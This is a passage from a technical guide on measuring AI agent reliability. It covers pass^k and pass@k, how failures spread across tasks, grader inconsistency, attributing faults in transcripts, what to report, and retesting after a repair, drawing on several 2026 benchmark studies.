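The five runs of each task also show whether the agent can repeat a success. The usual measure is pass^k, which tau-bench introduced. It is the chance that an agent completes a task in all of k independent runs. If the agent succeeds on a task with probability p, pass^k for that task is p^k. This is the same formula as for errors accumulating over steps, except that k counts whole runs instead of steps. The related measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of the k runs succeeds.

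The tester has to calculate pass^k for each task and then average the results. Raising the average success rate to the power k gives a different and usually much lower number, because it assumes that every task is equally hard. For a single task with few runs, raising the observed pass rate to the power k gives an estimate that is too high on average. Suppose the agent passed four runs out of five and the tester wants pass^3. There are ten ways to pick three of the five runs, and four of them include only passes, so the estimate is 0.4. Cubing the pass rate of 0.8 gives 0.51.

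An agent with 90% success in the clean condition could have failures spread over all 200 tasks or concentrated in a few.

| How the failures fall | Success | All five runs pass | At least one of five passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task passes 90% of the time | 90% | 59% | Over 99.9% |
| 150 tasks always pass, 40 pass sometimes, 10 never pass | 90% | 75% | 95% |
| 180 tasks always pass, 20 never pass | 90% | 90% | 90% |

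In the first row, any customer's task may fail, so the shop needs a general safeguard, such as checking every item number against the size the customer gave. In the last row, most customers can rely on the agent completely, and the shop should examine the 20 tasks one by one. Some may have a faulty answer key, and others may depend on the same rule, which the agent misreads. The middle row calls for both the safeguard and the task review, because the ten tasks that never pass account for half of the failures.

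Published results look most like the middle row. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that GPT-4o completed 61% of tasks in the original tau-bench shop on one try and 25% in all eight runs. If every task had been equally hard, it would have completed about 2% in all eight.

The same pattern holds for current models. In ShellBench, averaged over harnesses and effort levels, GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of single attempts. It passed at least one of three attempts on 75.1% of tasks and all three on 48.8%. If all tasks had been equally hard, it would have passed at least one attempt on about 95% of them and all three on about 24%. About two-thirds of its failed attempts were on tasks it failed all three times, and the rest were on tasks it passed once or twice. Across all models and harnesses, the average was 44.4% for a single attempt, 61.2% for at least one of three and 28.2% for all three.

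Some of the mixed results may come from the grading. A language model judged most of the tasks. When Koc and colleagues had it judge 40 unchanged pieces of work repeatedly, six received both a pass and a fail. Each run in the main results had only one judgement (Koc, 2026, *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks*). An inconsistent judge lowers the share of tasks that pass every time and makes failures look more evenly spread than they are.

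Some of the repeated failures come from a single requirement. In the restaurant task, the user asked for a recommendation and for the exact files behind the decision on budget and timing. The agents picked the right restaurant in 522 of 531 runs, but 331 runs failed only because the answer didn't name the required files. The harness seems to have mattered. With GPT-6.1 Sol, eight of nine runs in the Codex harness failed for this reason alone, compared with one of nine in OpenClaw. A developer who saw only the task's 28.6% success rate might have tried to improve how the agent chose restaurants.

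ShellBench tasks begin with one short request and involve no conversation, so they can't show whether failures over several turns are equally concentrated.

### What mixed results mean

Two agents with nearly the same success rate can differ in consistency. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tested models on aircraft emergency procedures, running each of 73 tasks three times. The success rate across all runs was 58.9% for qwen3.7-max and 59.4% for gemini-3.5-flash, but qwen3.7-max passed all three runs on 50.7% of the tasks, compared with 42.5% for gemini-3.5-flash.

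A stronger model may do better mainly because it is more consistent. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) tested agents that diagnose faults in computer systems, adapting Laban and colleagues' best-case and unreliability measures to three runs. Moving from the model Luna to the stronger Sol raised the share of cases solved at least once by only 2–7 percentage points, but cut the share solved in some runs but not all from 32–36% to 7–8%.

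A mixed result naturally suggests that the agent can do the task and merely slipped. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) takes this view of another benchmark, in which 22.5% of model-task combinations had mixed results. *AeroCopilotBench* offers some support. For ten of the 12 models, when the model left out a required step in a failed run, it had usually carried out that step in at least one of its other two runs of the same task.

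But an agent can also get mixed results by guessing between a blue jacket and a green one. A repair that makes it more consistent could lead it to ship the wrong jacket every time, so the tester should rule out lucky guesses in the passing runs before attempting the repair.

Consistent failure can point to a missing ability or to a flaw in the test. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analytical work, 11 of 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero on one of the three decision types, and the best agent reached 11%. Retrying won't help with such tasks. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), one model passed 24 tasks at least once in five runs but only 12 of them every time, so up to 12 unstable tasks could have counted as successes in a single run.

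### Fifty runs of the same task

Three or five runs are too few to distinguish a task the agent always passes from one it nearly always passes. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each run passes three in a row 73% of the time, but 50 in a row only about 0.5% of the time.

To select tasks for *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) ran Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking ten times on each of the 278 tau²-bench tasks and kept the 200 that had both successes and failures. They did the same with 400 of the Berkeley multi-turn items and again kept 200. They then ran three models 50 times on each selected task.

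| Model | tau²-bench tasks with mixed results (of 200) | Berkeley items with mixed results (of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 123 | 56 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking | 111 | 122 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 94 | 143 |

These counts seem to include only tasks with at least five successes and five failures, or at least eight of each for tasks in the training set, since they match the number of such tasks. If so, GPT-5-mini nearly always passed or nearly always failed each of 144 Berkeley items, but was much less predictable on tau²-bench. DeepSeek showed the opposite pattern. Whether failures are spread out or concentrated therefore depends on the combination of agent and tasks. The figures can't show what share of all tasks is unstable, because tasks that Qwen always passed or always failed in the first ten runs had already been removed.

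Gill and colleagues then tested whether successful and failed runs of the same task follow different paths. They converted each action, and each reply from the software or the simulated user, into numbers and trained programs to predict the outcome from them. On tau²-bench, their best program ranked a successful run above a failed run of the same task 93–95% of the time, depending on the model. So failures that look random from the score alone tend to follow recognizable patterns.

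This suggests attributing a failure by comparing passing and failing runs of the same task to find where they diverge. Every run starts from the same state, so this comparison is more informative than reading a failed run alone. But the runs include the simulated user's replies, and a program that read only the replies and results predicted the outcome almost as well as one that read only the agent's actions. Two runs may therefore diverge because the simulated user made a mistake. The tester still has to rerun the task from that point with that step changed to check whether it caused the failure.

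A program trained on one benchmark worked on new tasks and new models within that benchmark, but it did no better than an untrained program on other benchmarks. A business would probably have to collect its own runs to learn what its agent's failures look like.

### Comparison with where errors enter long tasks

Shares calculated from the four conditions can differ greatly from shares obtained by reading transcripts. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, most from the Who&When dataset. A language model read each transcript and recorded the earliest fault that led to the failure.

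| Kind of fault at the origin | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decision despite adequate information | 40 | 42% |
| Invented fact, result or argument | 25 | 26% |
| Observation misread or dropped | 10 | 11% |
| Garbled handoff between agents | 8 | 8% |
| Fault in a tool connection | 7 | 7% |
| Defective task description | 4 | 4% |
| Fault in an outside system | 1 | 1% |

A defective description accounts for 4% of these failures, whereas wording accounts for 42.5% in the invented shop. The two figures are compatible because the 4% comes from runs on fixed questions and programming tasks with no human user, which left little room for vague requests. These runs resemble the clean condition, where all the remaining failures are selection or execution errors. The first three rows, 79% of the runs, probably consist mostly of such errors, but the study has no category for similar instructions.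 A run in which the agent chose between two operations with the same description could have been counted in the first row.

Faults entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run and typically took another two-thirds of the run to become visible. In 72% of the runs, something in the transcript contradicted the mistake before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. For example, the jacket agent passes 1125 even though its lookup has listed 1124 as the blue medium. Wang and colleagues judged that an independent reader of the unused evidence could have caught the error in 74% of the runs, but they didn't rerun any tasks to test this.

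A second, independent fault also contributed to many of the failures. The paper reports 34 such runs in one place and 26 in another, but even 26 is more than a quarter of the failures. Repairing only the earliest fault may not have been enough in these runs, which is a reason to test combinations of repairs as well as single ones.

People have not systematically checked the labels. On the Who&When runs, the labels came within one step of the earlier human labels 59% of the time. Wang and colleagues found one problem without using labels, by searching the text of all the Who&When transcripts. In 26 of the 58 runs from the hand-built team, a content filter at the model's provider had stopped the supervising agent. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then produced a final answer that no agent had written, and in 21 the dataset attributes the failure to an agent other than the supervisor.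 Some of the accuracy scores for automatic labelling on this dataset therefore measure agreement with doubtful labels. In the invented test, crashes like these would raise the execution share unless the tester counted them separately.

### What to report

Milletarì and Kundu recommend publishing average success, pass@k and pass^k with their uncertainty, plus enough detail about individual tasks to show where an agent got worse. A report on causes needs several more items.

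| What to report | In the invented example |
|---|---|
| Size of the test | 200 tasks, five runs in each of four conditions |
| Agent and simulated user | Model versions, settings, full instructions and dates |
| The faults themselves | The text of every vague request and of both sets of descriptions |
| Success in each condition | 90%, 78%, 82% and 60% |
| Effects with margins | Wording 12 points ± 5, combination 10 ± 7 |
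| Shares and how the tester split the combination | 17, 13, 4 and 6 points, with an equal split |
| How common each fault is in real use | One vague customer in five, and the shares that follow |
| Responsibility for wording failures | How often the agent could have asked and didn't |
| Errors of the test | Mistakes by the simulated user and grader, crashes, and every run left out |
| Repeated success | pass^5 in each condition, with the number of tasks that always, sometimes and never passed |

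A file of each task's results should accompany the report so that others can recalculate the margins or split the combination differently. pass^k measures reliability only across repeated attempts at an identical task. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) treats robustness to rewording and tolerance of software faults as separate parts of reliability, and an agent can do well on one part and badly on another. The wording effect measures part of an agent's robustness to rewording, but testing its fault tolerance requires introducing faults into the operations themselves.

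### Retesting after a repair

After repairing a fault, the shop should test the agent on tasks that nobody used to find the fault or design the repair. A developer who has read 50 failed jacket exchanges may write a description that works only for jackets. Rerunning only the failures is even more misleading, because many of them would pass the second time without any repair.

The tester should therefore set aside a second group of tasks at the start, with different products, customers and wording. In the retest, the old and new versions of the agent should both attempt these tasks the same number of times. Both should run in the same period, because a provider may change the underlying model from one month to the next. The simulated user and the grader should also stay the same.

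The average success rate can rise while an agent gets worse at some tasks. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after further training on business tasks. Its success rate on 104 banking tasks rose from 47.9% to 62.4%, with 69 tasks improving and 28 getting worse. Some of those changes were chance, but 46 were larger than chance would easily explain, compared with about five expected from random variation alone. Similarly, a new description of `exchange_item` could lead the agent to call it for customers who want a refund, so the retest needs to include refund and cancellation tasks as well as exchanges.

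The tester should write down the expected gain before the retest. In the invented shop, with one vague customer in five, distinct descriptions should raise success by 10 points. With 200 unseen tasks in the same proportions and a standard deviation of 0.35, the margin of error is about 5 points. A gain of 9 would support both the repair and the diagnosis. A gain of 2 would mean either that the new descriptions don't work on unfamiliar tasks or that similar instructions caused fewer failures than the first test suggested. Running the unseen tasks with an unrelated operation in place of `return_item` would help distinguish these explanations, since a large gain would show that the agent still confuses the two original operations.
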